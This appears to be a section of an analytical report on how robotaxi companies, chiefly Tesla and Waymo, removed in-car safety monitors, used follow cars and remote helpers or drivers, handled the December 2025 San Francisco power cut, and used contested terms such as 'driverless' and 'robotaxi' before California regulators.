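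Tesla's mileage suggests that much of the growth was real. Its cars drove their first 380,000 miles without monitors by late July, averaging about 15,000 a week. To pass one million by 3 September, as James reported they did, they must have averaged more than 100,000 a week after that. Those miles include other cities, but a correction to a website cannot explain a sevenfold increase in weekly mileage.

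In early September, Fortune (2026) and The Texas Tribune (2026) both reported more than 200 Teslas without monitors in six cities in Texas and Florida. They ran the same passage, based on the tracker, so the two reports share a single count.

The best estimate for when monitored rides ended in Austin is therefore early August 2026, almost fourteen months after the launch. This estimate is based on observers' reports because Tesla doesn't publish fleet data. Bonk thought this made the news more credible than an announcement from Musk would have been.

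### What Tesla has disclosed about its decision

Musk told investors in April 2026 that the limiting factor for expansion was "rigorous validation", according to Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). An analyst later asked which safety measures Tesla used and how it was performing on them, suggesting miles per intervention, per accident and per death.

Elluswamy answered that Tesla tracked basically all of these measures. The company has a large fleet of test cars across the country, and engineers simulate what would have happened after each intervention. Tesla then decides whether to expand. He gave no current figure for any measure and no threshold that the software had to reach.

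The replays are the right kind of evidence, but without the results nobody outside Tesla can judge whether the software was ready in January. Waymo hasn't published its thresholds either, but it has named its criteria and said who decides. It also publishes enough mileage and crash data for others to check how its decisions turned out.

Musk offered one standard on the call. He said Tesla didn't want "a single accidental injury" and hadn't had one. That is true only if the monitor who sought medical evaluation after a rear-end crash doesn't count. An injury-free record is also a poor test of whether a small fleet is ready. By the insurance institute's benchmark, human drivers would more likely than not have caused no injury crash over the distance Tesla's cars had driven without monitors by then.

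An investor asked why, if validation was the bottleneck, Tesla didn't deploy thousands of cars to remove its safety drivers sooner. Elluswamy replied that Tesla was enlarging its test fleet and also using data from customers' cars. Musk added that it made no sense to expand to a very large scale while Tesla knew of software improvements that would make the cars safer. He meant version 15, which he expected by early 2027 at the latest. The robotaxis were then running variants of version 14.3.

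This is a reason to limit the fleet, but Tesla can't use it to decide when to remove a monitor. A better version is nearly always on the way, so a company that waited for the last improvement would never launch. Tesla needed a level of safety it considered sufficient, and it evidently decided that version 14 had reached that level for a small fleet.

Musk also said that much of what limited the service was convenience rather than safety. Cars hesitated to cross railway tracks, or kept circling a block because construction had closed the road they were meant to take. Several Robotaxis got stuck in a line waiting to turn left after a Waymo had crashed into a bus. But on Tesla's next earnings call, in July, Musk said safety was the constraint, according to DSHR's Blog.

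Both could be true, because the line between safety and convenience is less clear than Musk suggested. A stopped car only annoys its passenger on a quiet street but can cause a crash near fast traffic, so Waymo's criterion for stuck cars includes an estimate of how much they add to the crash rate. Stops also become a bigger problem without a monitor, who can call for help at once or, as one did in Austin, get out and drive the car round the corner.

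In August, a passenger filmed a Tesla without a monitor edging back and forth at a kerb extension and then driving through a row of plastic posts. Street View images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024. One video can't establish how often this happens, and a remote operator may have approved the manoeuvre. Tesla hasn't published a standard defining the "notable" incidents it claims to have avoided, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this one would count. Waymo's criterion for bugs would require engineers to consider what the same mistake could do if the obstacle weren't plastic.

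### A driving test that companies don't run themselves

Researchers at the University of Michigan have proposed that an independent body test automated cars before companies deploy them widely. In the first version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the assessment began with a Driver Licensing Test. In the October 2026 version, this became the Behavioral Competency Test, and a Driving Intelligence Test follows it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*.

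The competency test resembles a human driving test. The car faces situations such as another vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, at several levels of difficulty. To set the levels for cut-ins, the researchers compared the braking each test case required with how hard human drivers had braked in 11,701 real examples. They left out cases that were trivial or impossible. The car attempts each remaining case three times and fails the whole test if it collides even once.

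The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated city traffic. Since crashes are rare, the simulation makes nearby vehicles behave dangerously more often than real ones do, and then corrects for having done so:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [P(x) / q(x)] × C(x)

Here n is the number of simulated drives, P(x) is the probability of drive x in ordinary traffic, q(x) is its probability in the test, and C(x) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. If a dangerous cut-in happens on one drive in 10,000 in ordinary traffic and one in 10 in the test, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. This weighting lets the researchers observe many crashes without overestimating how often they happen in ordinary traffic.

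*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, a free Level 4 system that researchers use widely. The system passed 6 of 14 competencies. It avoided every pedestrian at a crosswalk but collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In the traffic simulation, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The test also revealed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

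These results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, since Autoware may well be much worse than the software they use. The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 on a test track, and it passed both competencies they tried. It was running version 12.5.5 of the software Tesla sells to customers, two generations behind the software in its robotaxis.

The Michigan testers would measure the driving themselves and put every company's cars through the same situations, whereas an assessor under UL 4600 examines the company's argument. Unlike a supervised road trial, the simulation has no monitor, so its crash rate would reflect the software alone. If Tesla had taken such a test before June 2025, outsiders would have had a much better idea of whether its Austin cars needed their monitors.

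The competency test has a statistical weakness. Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence that a car has each skill, but they assume a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Their own argument that modern driving software fails unpredictably is a reason to doubt this. Three attempts at each case may also be too few, since a car that crashed on one attempt in ten would still pass all three 73% of the time.

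The simulation's results depend on how realistic its traffic is. Its simulated human drivers crash at almost exactly the real rate for Michigan, but the researchers had adjusted how often those drivers make mistakes to match real crash data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The trial also covered only streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and without rain or snow, so a company could pass it even if its cars drive into closed freeway lanes.

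The testers wouldn't need to know how a company's software works, but they would need to run it in their simulator. Companies that treat crash descriptions as trade secrets may refuse to allow this, and the Texas DMV could not make them agree.

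## People outside the car: follow cars, remote helpers and remote drivers

After a company takes its employee out of the car, other employees may still follow in a second vehicle, respond to the car's requests for help from a control room or, at Tesla, sometimes drive it remotely. They are supervising the car if its safety depends on one of them noticing a danger and acting in time, but if it can reach a safe stop without them, their job is to keep the service running.

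### Follow cars in Austin

On 22 January 2026, Elon Musk announced rides in Austin with "no safety monitor in the car". The same day, a Robotaxi customer posted a video of two of the taxis, each closely followed by a black Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026) concluded that the black cars "undoubtedly" carried monitors ready to intervene.

The video is good evidence that company cars were following the taxis, but it can't show what the people in those cars could do. They could not reach the taxis' brakes. Electrek guessed that Tesla may have given them a radio stop button or a direct line to a remote operator.

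A follow car is a poor place to supervise from, even with a stop button. The taxi blocks much of the crew's view ahead, and many dangerous mistakes are failures to act. A taxi that hasn't detected a pedestrian looks much the same from behind as one driving normally. The crew could spot a drift into the wrong lane more easily, but they might still react too late.

The crew would have been more useful once a taxi had stopped, because they could reach the passengers quickly and drive the taxi out of the way. That is one possible answer to Electrek's question of why Tesla would need a follow car if its software were ready. But if Tesla was relying on the crew to stop a moving taxi, the rides were still supervised.

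In *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, Hurd (2026) expected the monitors to keep following the taxis in other cars as long as the software sometimes needed human help. Days later, Tesla said it no longer used follow cars. A handful of taxis would have driven only a few thousand miles by then, far too few for their crash record to justify the change.

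### How a car asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All except Tesla replied that these employees advise the vehicles but do not drive them. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its remote specialists to the dispatchers who give information to human truck drivers.

In remote assistance, the car starts the exchange. In an example from Motional's letter, a car that meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point stops, contacts the control centre and proposes a plan. The helper can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and stays put if something is in the way. Motional's helpers get only the exterior camera views. Zoox's can also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see the software's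 planned next move.

Waymo's helpers do anything from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each request goes to an available person with the right certification, who returns to a general pool after answering. Waymo says in its letter that the average wait is "a matter of seconds" and that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before a helper answers. The software can also reject or delay a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

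If the connection fails, a Waymo keeps driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Motional, Nuro and Zoox also design their cars to reach a safe stop without help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) argues that such stops show how much the cars rely on timely human information. The cars do rely on it to continue some trips, but that is different from relying on it to avoid a crash. When a safety driver falls asleep, nobody is left to catch the software's next mistake, whereas a car whose remote helper falls asleep waits at the kerb or, worse, in a traffic lane.

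For the same reason, network delay matters less than the senator's office suggests. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. A car doing 30 mph travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, which would be a serious problem for someone steering it but makes little difference to someone answering a question sent by a stationary car. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

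Wrong answers are a bigger worry. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore unsafe advice. But according to the senator's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. The office asked whether a slow connection was to blame, which seems unlikely because a delay of a fraction of a second would rarely hide a stop sign. The car relied on the helper to interpret the scene, which is part of a driver's job, even though the helper wasn't operating the controls.

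### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they sent a request to a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced this check out of caution during its early deployment.

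Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC a timeline of the day. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins sending cars back to its depots because its own facilities have lost power |
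| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and cars wait longer for answers |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stuck robotaxis |

Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after the requests surged, and the suspension did not free the cars already stuck. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. In seven of the 42 incidents reported to the city, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes.

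Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes when they could not proceed without outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two, which accounts for the rest. But the city recorded at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved stuck cars.

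Neither Waymo's account of the power cut nor the city's describes a collision. The cars stopped without needing a human to act in time, so the incident is not evidence that Waymo was secretly supervising them. It does show that stopping can protect a car's passengers but endanger someone waiting for an ambulance.

### Why the queue grew

It is unclear from Waymo's public figures why its helpers fell so far behind. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute between noon and 11 p.m. Even if every crossing had taken 30 seconds of a helper's time, six helpers could have handled the average load. With ten times as many crossings a minute, Waymo would have needed about 53. In February it had about 70 on duty at any time across all its cities.

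The requests may have come in an even sharper burst, or each answer may have taken longer than usual. Waymo may also have had too few people certified to answer this question, and stuck cars may have generated further requests. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if helpers deal with each car separately.

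Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The staffing was a management problem, but Waymo had also programmed the cars to wait for an answer and gave them no good alternative if none came.

A sudden rise in requests for remote help at dark traffic signals now sets off an internal alert at Waymo, so managers should be able to react sooner. Waymo can also now notify its cars that an area has lost power. Product director Chinmay Jain said at a city hearing in March that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

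This should prevent the same queue from forming, but it also removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can work without that check, but the evidence is limited because Waymo has not published how many of them a helper confirmed.

City supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked at the hearing how Waymo could justify depending on helpers in the Philippines during an emergency. Jain replied that the helpers' location had made no difference in December. He was probably right, because an extra tenth of a second of network delay cannot explain waits of several minutes.

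Waymo had less excuse for being hard to reach, because dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls to its hotline during an emergency in June 2025 without getting an effective response. California's new requirement to answer such calls within 30 seconds should help, although a quick answer doesn't guarantee that the car will be moved.

Waymo was also slow to tell the public what had happened. At a CPUC hearing on 9 January, its lawyer said the number of stopped cars was confidential, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). He also described the stops in front of emergency vehicles as "of short duration", according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later, and the city reported the 40-minute ambulance delay in February.

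### When someone at a desk can drive the car

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, dated 26 March 2026, the company's remote operators can talk to passengers, unlock doors, restart systems, change the destination and nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive the car, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla said the purpose of remote driving was to move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for somebody to reach it.

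According to the letter, operators watch a queue of help requests during normal driving and connect to a car only when the system assigns them one. If this is true, they do not replace the monitor who used to sit in the car, because they could not take over in time to prevent a crash at 30 mph. The "safety-critical interventions" Tesla had mentioned to the CPUC may be cases such as a car stranded on a railway crossing. But Tesla's list of commands is not exhaustive, so it does not rule out a remote stop button.

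While an operator is driving, safety depends on a person noticing and acting in time. The two crashes in which remote drivers hit a fence and a barricade happened at 8 and 9 mph, within the speed limit that Tesla described. The limit makes a crash less severe but does not prevent one. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston. In its report of that crash, Tesla entered "Remote" as the type of driver for the first time in 22 crash reports.

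Markey had asked each company for details of any crash in which remote staff played a part. Motional said it had had no such crashes. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential. Tesla skipped the question and wrote that some of the information he wanted would reveal trade secrets. Both Austin crashes had already happened, but the public did not learn about the remote drivers until Tesla released its crash descriptions in May.

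Waymo has a limited tool for moving a car remotely. If a car stops in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Because the tool exists, Waymo's statement that nobody can start driving its cars remotely is slightly too strong, but the tool could not prevent a crash in normal driving.

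The table combines the companies' letters with the further answers they gave to the senator's office.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | Where they work | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (abroad) |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
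| Zoox | No | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Aurora | No | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |

Tesla's missing delay figure matters most because only Tesla's remote staff steer the cars. At 10 mph, a car moves more than four feet during a delay of 300 milliseconds, before the operator has begun to react. Tesla wrote that the system checks the connection before it accepts commands, but did not say what the car does if the connection fails while an operator is driving.

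### Permits and licences in California

California's April 2026 rules require remote drivers to hold a special permit and remote assistants to hold a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. Both must also meet training standards. The DMV had first proposed requiring the permit for both.

Tesla's operators would probably count as remote drivers if the company ran driverless cars in California and let the operators use the same controls. The permit requirement does not affect Tesla's current Bay Area service, because those cars are Level 2.

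The licence requirement could be a problem for Waymo because about half its helpers work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, though Waymo trains them on the road rules that apply where its cars drive. Tesla told the CPUC in February, before the new rules, that the DMV required remote operators to have American licences. Sidley's summary of the rules mentions only a valid licence, so it is unclear whether a Philippine one is enough.

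The DMV has good reason to treat remote drivers more strictly than remote assistants, since a driver's mistake can immediately cause a crash. But the school bus incident shows that an assistant can also lead a car to drive dangerously, so assistants need to know the traffic rules where the car is driving.

### How many cars each person handles

Waymo told Markey that the number of vehicles per remote operator was confidential, but it had published enough to work out an average. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 helpers on duty at any time, 3,000 cars and more than four million miles a week.

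Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. At an average of 15 mph, four million miles take about 267,000 hours to drive. That is one helper for every 23 moving cars, or less than three minutes of human attention for each hour of driving. Nobody could supervise 23 cars the way a safety driver supervises one, so the figures support Waymo's claim that its helpers respond to requests rather than watch each car continuously.

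The average doesn't show how many cars a helper handles at a busy time or how many requests are waiting. It also uses February 2026 figures, and the fleet has grown since. Waymo's November 2026 recalls appear to cover 4,488 vehicles. If it still had 70 helpers on duty then, there would have been about 64 cars per helper, up from 43 in February, counting parked cars in both figures.

Tesla has not disclosed how many remote operators it employs, so the same calculation is impossible. In June 2026 it had only about 20 Austin cars running without monitors on board, few enough for each to have its own remote monitor. Tesla's letter describes a different arrangement, but there is no independent confirmation of it. The certification company TÜV SÜD did audit Waymo's remote programme in 2025. Waymo reports that the auditors checked whether the work met the definition of remote assistance and found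 that it followed the industry's guidelines.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo argued that the number of requests reveals little because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to a raw count, but Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions that changed the car's driving plan, which Markey had requested. In March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had urged NHTSA to investigate and was preparing legislation to require companies to report on their remote operations.

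Emergency services also need to know how many helpers a company can add when hundreds of cars in one city need help at once. Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added.

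## What companies meant by driverless, unsupervised and robotaxi

On 13 February 2026 Tesla told the CPUC that California law does not count Level 2 cars, such as those in its Bay Area service, as autonomous vehicles. In a footnote to the same filing, Tesla wrote that it had operated "an autonomous rideshare service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025". Until three weeks before the filing, every Austin car that carried the public also had a safety monitor on board, and most still did when Tesla filed. Whether the footnote was true depends on what "autonomous" means, and companies and regulators use that word and "driverless" in at least five ways.

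### Five meanings

In its loosest sense, which California's DMV uses, "driverless" means that nobody sits in the driver's seat. A customer booking a driverless taxi would more likely expect no employee in the car at all.

A stricter meaning is that nobody is watching the car in real time, ready to step in. This meaning matters most for safety and is the hardest to check. Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean only that no employee is aboard, although the word suggests the stricter meaning.

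"Autonomous" can also describe a car's design, as it does in the legal definition the CPUC uses, so a Level 4 car is still autonomous when a safety driver is at the wheel.

A driverless permit doesn't always allow a company to carry passengers without a safety driver, though news reports sometimes treat a company as driverless because it holds one. When Nuro received a CPUC permit for a passenger pilot, it could already test cars in California with nobody at the wheel, but it needed a safety driver whenever it carried passengers under the pilot, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*.

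| Meaning | Tesla, Austin, July 2025 | Nuro's first California passenger pilot | Tesla, Bay Area | Waymo, California city streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the driver's seat | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No employee in the car | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody watching in real time | No | No | No | Yes, by Waymo's account |
| Level 4 by the maker's declaration | Tesla called the rides autonomous | Yes | No, Level 2 | Yes |
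| Holder of a driverless permit | Texas issued none | Yes, for testing | No | Yes |

Waymo meets all five definitions, but its cars still get human help. Waymo wrote that nearly all its long stops during the San Francisco power cut ended with the cars "driving fully autonomously", although in many cases a remote helper had presumably answered a question first. The cars did drive themselves away, but a reader could easily have taken the phrase to mean that they had also resolved the stops without help.

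### What companies said and who was in the car

In the table, "narrowly true" means a statement is true under one of the looser meanings but not under the meaning a passenger would probably assume.

| Date | Statement | Who was in the cars | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Waymo: fully self-driving cars are on public roads near Phoenix | Nobody at the wheel; at first an employee in the back | Narrowly true |
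| April 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020 | Missed forecast |
| April 2022 | Baidu: driverless ride-hailing in Beijing | An employee in the front passenger seat | Narrowly true |
| June 2022 | CPUC, on Cruise's permit: paid rides without a driver in the car | No safety driver | True |
| January 2025 | Musk: Teslas with no one in them in Austin by June | In June, a monitor in every car | Missed forecast |
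| July 2025 | Tesla: rides outside California are "conducted autonomously" | A monitor in the front passenger seat | Narrowly true at best |
| October 2025 | Tesla: a quarter of a million Austin miles with nobody in the driver's seat | A monitor in every car, at the wheel on highways | Narrowly true, and doubtful for highways |
| October 2025 | Musk: no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of the year | On 31 December, an employee on every public ride | Missed forecast |
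| 22 January 2026 | Musk: "no safety monitor in the car" in Austin | Nobody in a few cars, with company cars following | True |
| 28 January 2026 | Waymo: the leading US provider of paid driverless rides | Nobody | True |
| 13 February 2026 | Tesla: an "autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025 | A monitor in most cars | Narrowly true at best |
| December 2026 | Tesla's Robotaxi page: a "driverless experience" | Nobody in Texas and Florida; a safety driver in the Bay Area | True in Texas and Florida, false in the Bay Area |

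Musk's forecasts were badly wrong, and they shrank as the deadlines approached. In July 2025 he was still predicting autonomous rides for about half the US population by the end of the year. By October he was talking about parts of one city. Anyone who had followed these forecasts since 2019 had good reason to discount the next one heavily. But a forecast that turned out wrong was false when he made it only if he did not believe it, and nobody outside Tesla can show that.

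When Tesla gave investors a mileage figure in October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI software, was careful to say that nobody was in the driver's seat. He did not claim that the cars were empty. But Tesla had moved its monitors behind the wheel for highway trips seven weeks earlier. Unless Tesla had left those trips out of the total, his statement was not quite true even under the loosest of the five meanings.

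The January announcement was literally accurate, because a person in a following car is not in the taxi, but customers could not tell from it whether anyone was still supervising.

The Austin footnote wasn't clearly false either. Under California's definition, its truth depends on whether Tesla relied on the monitors to catch mistakes, and Tesla has not published the evidence needed to determine that.

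The same difficulty applies to Waymo. In its January 2026 letter to the CPUC, Waymo said it had launched "the world's first and largest" ride-hailing service using fully autonomous vehicles. Its paid service opened with safety drivers in the cars, so the claim to be first holds only if "autonomous" refers to the design, or if Waymo dates the launch from the start of public driverless rides in 2020. If Waymo can use "autonomous" to refer to the design, the presence of monitors alone isn't a reason to object to Tesla's footnote. The better objection is that Waymo has shown since its launch that its cars can operate without safety drivers, while Tesla had barely begun to show this about its own cars when it wrote the footnote.

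Cruise's permit was accurately described but narrow. It allowed 30 cars to operate on selected San Francisco streets at up to 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and not in heavy rain or fog, according to TaxiPoint's *Fully Autonomous Fare Paying Taxis Arrive*.

### How mileage, crash and fleet figures mix the meanings

In July 2026 Tesla reported 2.5 million paid robotaxi miles, of which 380,000, or about 15%, had no monitor aboard. Its claim of "zero notable incidents" covered only those 380,000 miles. Even if this means no crashes, that is too few miles to show that the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Applying the claim to all 2.5 million miles by mistake would change that conclusion, because a crash-free record over that distance would rule out crash rates worse than one per 830,000 miles.

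Drivers may have driven some of the other 2.1 million miles without the software. Tesla (2025) wrote to the CPUC in October 2025 that it had completed more than 40,000 rides in California, and that "almost 100%" of them had used FSD (Supervised) "at some point". Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* pointed out that a ride would count even if the driver switched the software on for only one block. It added that outsiders can't learn how much of each ride the software drives because Tesla opposes the reports that would show it.

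The label also affects which crashes get counted. Tesla told the CPUC that it had reported only three incidents involving its Bay Area cars to NHTSA. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist, and in the other two, another vehicle hit a Tesla from behind. This record is hard to compare with the Austin one, which looks much worse, because the reporting rules differ. As Tesla (2025) explained in a later filing, federal reports on Level 2 cars cover crashes involving a death, hospital treatment, an airbag or a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. Operators of Level 4 cars have had to report kerb scrapes too. The same driving could therefore have produced a higher crash count if Tesla had run the cars as Level 4.

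Fleet counts have a similar problem, because the Texas register includes authorised cars whether or not they are in service. It listed 42 Tesla robotaxis in late May 2026, but days later only about 20 cars were running in Austin without monitors.

### The dispute over names at the CPUC

In the rulemaking that the CPUC opened in August 2025, Uber proposed rules on how carriers using Level 2 systems describe their cars, so that passengers aren't misled into thinking the cars are autonomous. Tesla opposed the proposal in November 2025.

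In January 2026 the CPUC asked the companies whether it should restrict terms such as "robotaxi" and "self-driving". In another question on the same list, the CPUC itself blurred the terms by referring to "a drivered vehicle offering an AV/driverless feature (such as Tesla)".

Waymo replied that the CPUC should bar carriers from calling a Level 2 service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". It also wanted carriers to describe their cars consistently in all advertising and public statements, and to tell riders that the driver must monitor the car continuously.

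Tesla made two arguments against the ban. The first was that California already prohibits misleading advertising. The DMV can act against false statements in vehicle advertisements, and two broader laws cover services as well as goods. One makes a misleading statement a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $2,500. The other lets customers sue, individually or as a class, for damages and a court order.

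These laws cover misleading taxi advertisements, so Tesla is right that some protection already exists without CPUC action. But someone has to bring a case and prove that a particular name misleads. A list of prohibited terms would settle that question in advance for Tesla and its competitors.

Tesla's second argument was that naming rules would exceed the CPUC's jurisdiction over autonomous vehicles. Its charter-party permit for the Bay Area service weakens that argument, because by statute the CPUC "may supervise and regulate every charter-party carrier of passengers", regardless of how automated the car is. Tesla also said it would accept reasonable rules on driver training and advance notice for Level 2 services, as long as the CPUC considered them separately from this rulemaking. So its objection works better against making the rules in this proceeding than against the CPUC's power to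 make them. A ban on particular words could still face a free-speech challenge, a defence Tesla has used against the DMV.

Waymo's proposal has a flaw that favors Waymo, because it would restrict names by the car's automation level and not by who is inside. A company could still advertise a Level 4 car with a safety driver as "driverless", as Waymo could have done in Phoenix in 2018. But Tesla could not use the word for a Level 2 car that looks the same to the passenger. A rule reserving "driverless" for rides with no employee aboard would be easier for passengers to understand and for inspectors to check.

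The CPUC has adopted neither kind of rule, as far as its published documents show. Commissioner Matthew Baker set the issues for the first stage of the rulemaking on 14 April 2026, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), which concerns a separate complaint against Waymo. His September draft decision covers all of those issues except children travelling alone. It does not address names, so any naming rule would have to come later.

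CPUC deputy executive director Pat Tsen said publicly in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", Electrek reported. The statement clarifies the service's legal status but doesn't stop Tesla from using the Robotaxi name.

### The DMV's case over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

California's DMV had already used existing advertising law to accuse Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot, introduced in 2014, and Full Self-Driving Capability, introduced in 2016. Tesla responded that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

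An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in 2025. At the hearings, one of Tesla's lawyers said that cars with Full Self-Driving capabilities "are currently not capable of driving themselves", according to the investment platform Webull. That same summer, Tesla was calling its Austin rides autonomous. The Austin cars ran a modified version of the software, which few people reading both statements would have known. The statements are compatible if the Austin cars could do something that customers' cars could not.

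The judge ruled against Tesla, and the California DMV adopted the decision on 16 December 2025, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge said the Autopilot name was part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

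The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV dropped the threat to suspend the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the sales suspension. Tesla could either stop using the Autopilot name or confirm that its cars could operate without active human monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

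The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had earlier changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise, so the DMV imposed no suspension.

Tesla is also asking a California court to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Its lawyers say that the DMV never showed that anyone had been misled, and that buyers see clear and repeated disclaimers, according to iTiger's *Tesla Motors Challenges California DMV Over False Advertising Ruling on Autopilot Claims*. Tesla had earlier said that "not one single customer" came forward in the case. That is weak evidence that nobody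 was misled, since buyers of Full Self-Driving are pursuing a separate class action. Tesla has already complied with the ruling, but it may be fighting it because those buyers could try to use the finding against it.

Tesla's complaint against the DMV and its reply to Waymo at the CPUC are both dated 13 February 2026. In the reply, Tesla cited the DMV's enforcement powers as a reason not to regulate the word "robotaxi", while in the complaint it challenged the DMV's most prominent use of those powers. These positions are consistent because a company can accept a law and dispute how an agency applied it. But the case shows how slowly the existing law works, since the DMV reached its decision nine years after Tesla introduced the Full Self-Driving name.

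The ruling doesn't cover "Robotaxi". The judge's reasoning might extend to it, because in both cases the name suggests more automation than the small print allows. An important difference is that a car buyer who misunderstands "Full Self-Driving" may stop watching the road, a risk that doesn't arise with taxi passengers because they aren't driving.

### Britain's reserved words

Britain has taken an approach closer to Waymo's. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows ministers to reserve certain terms for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. It also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, whichever words the advertiser uses. Reserving the terms requires further regulations, and the government doesn't plan to bring the whole Act into effect until late 2027.

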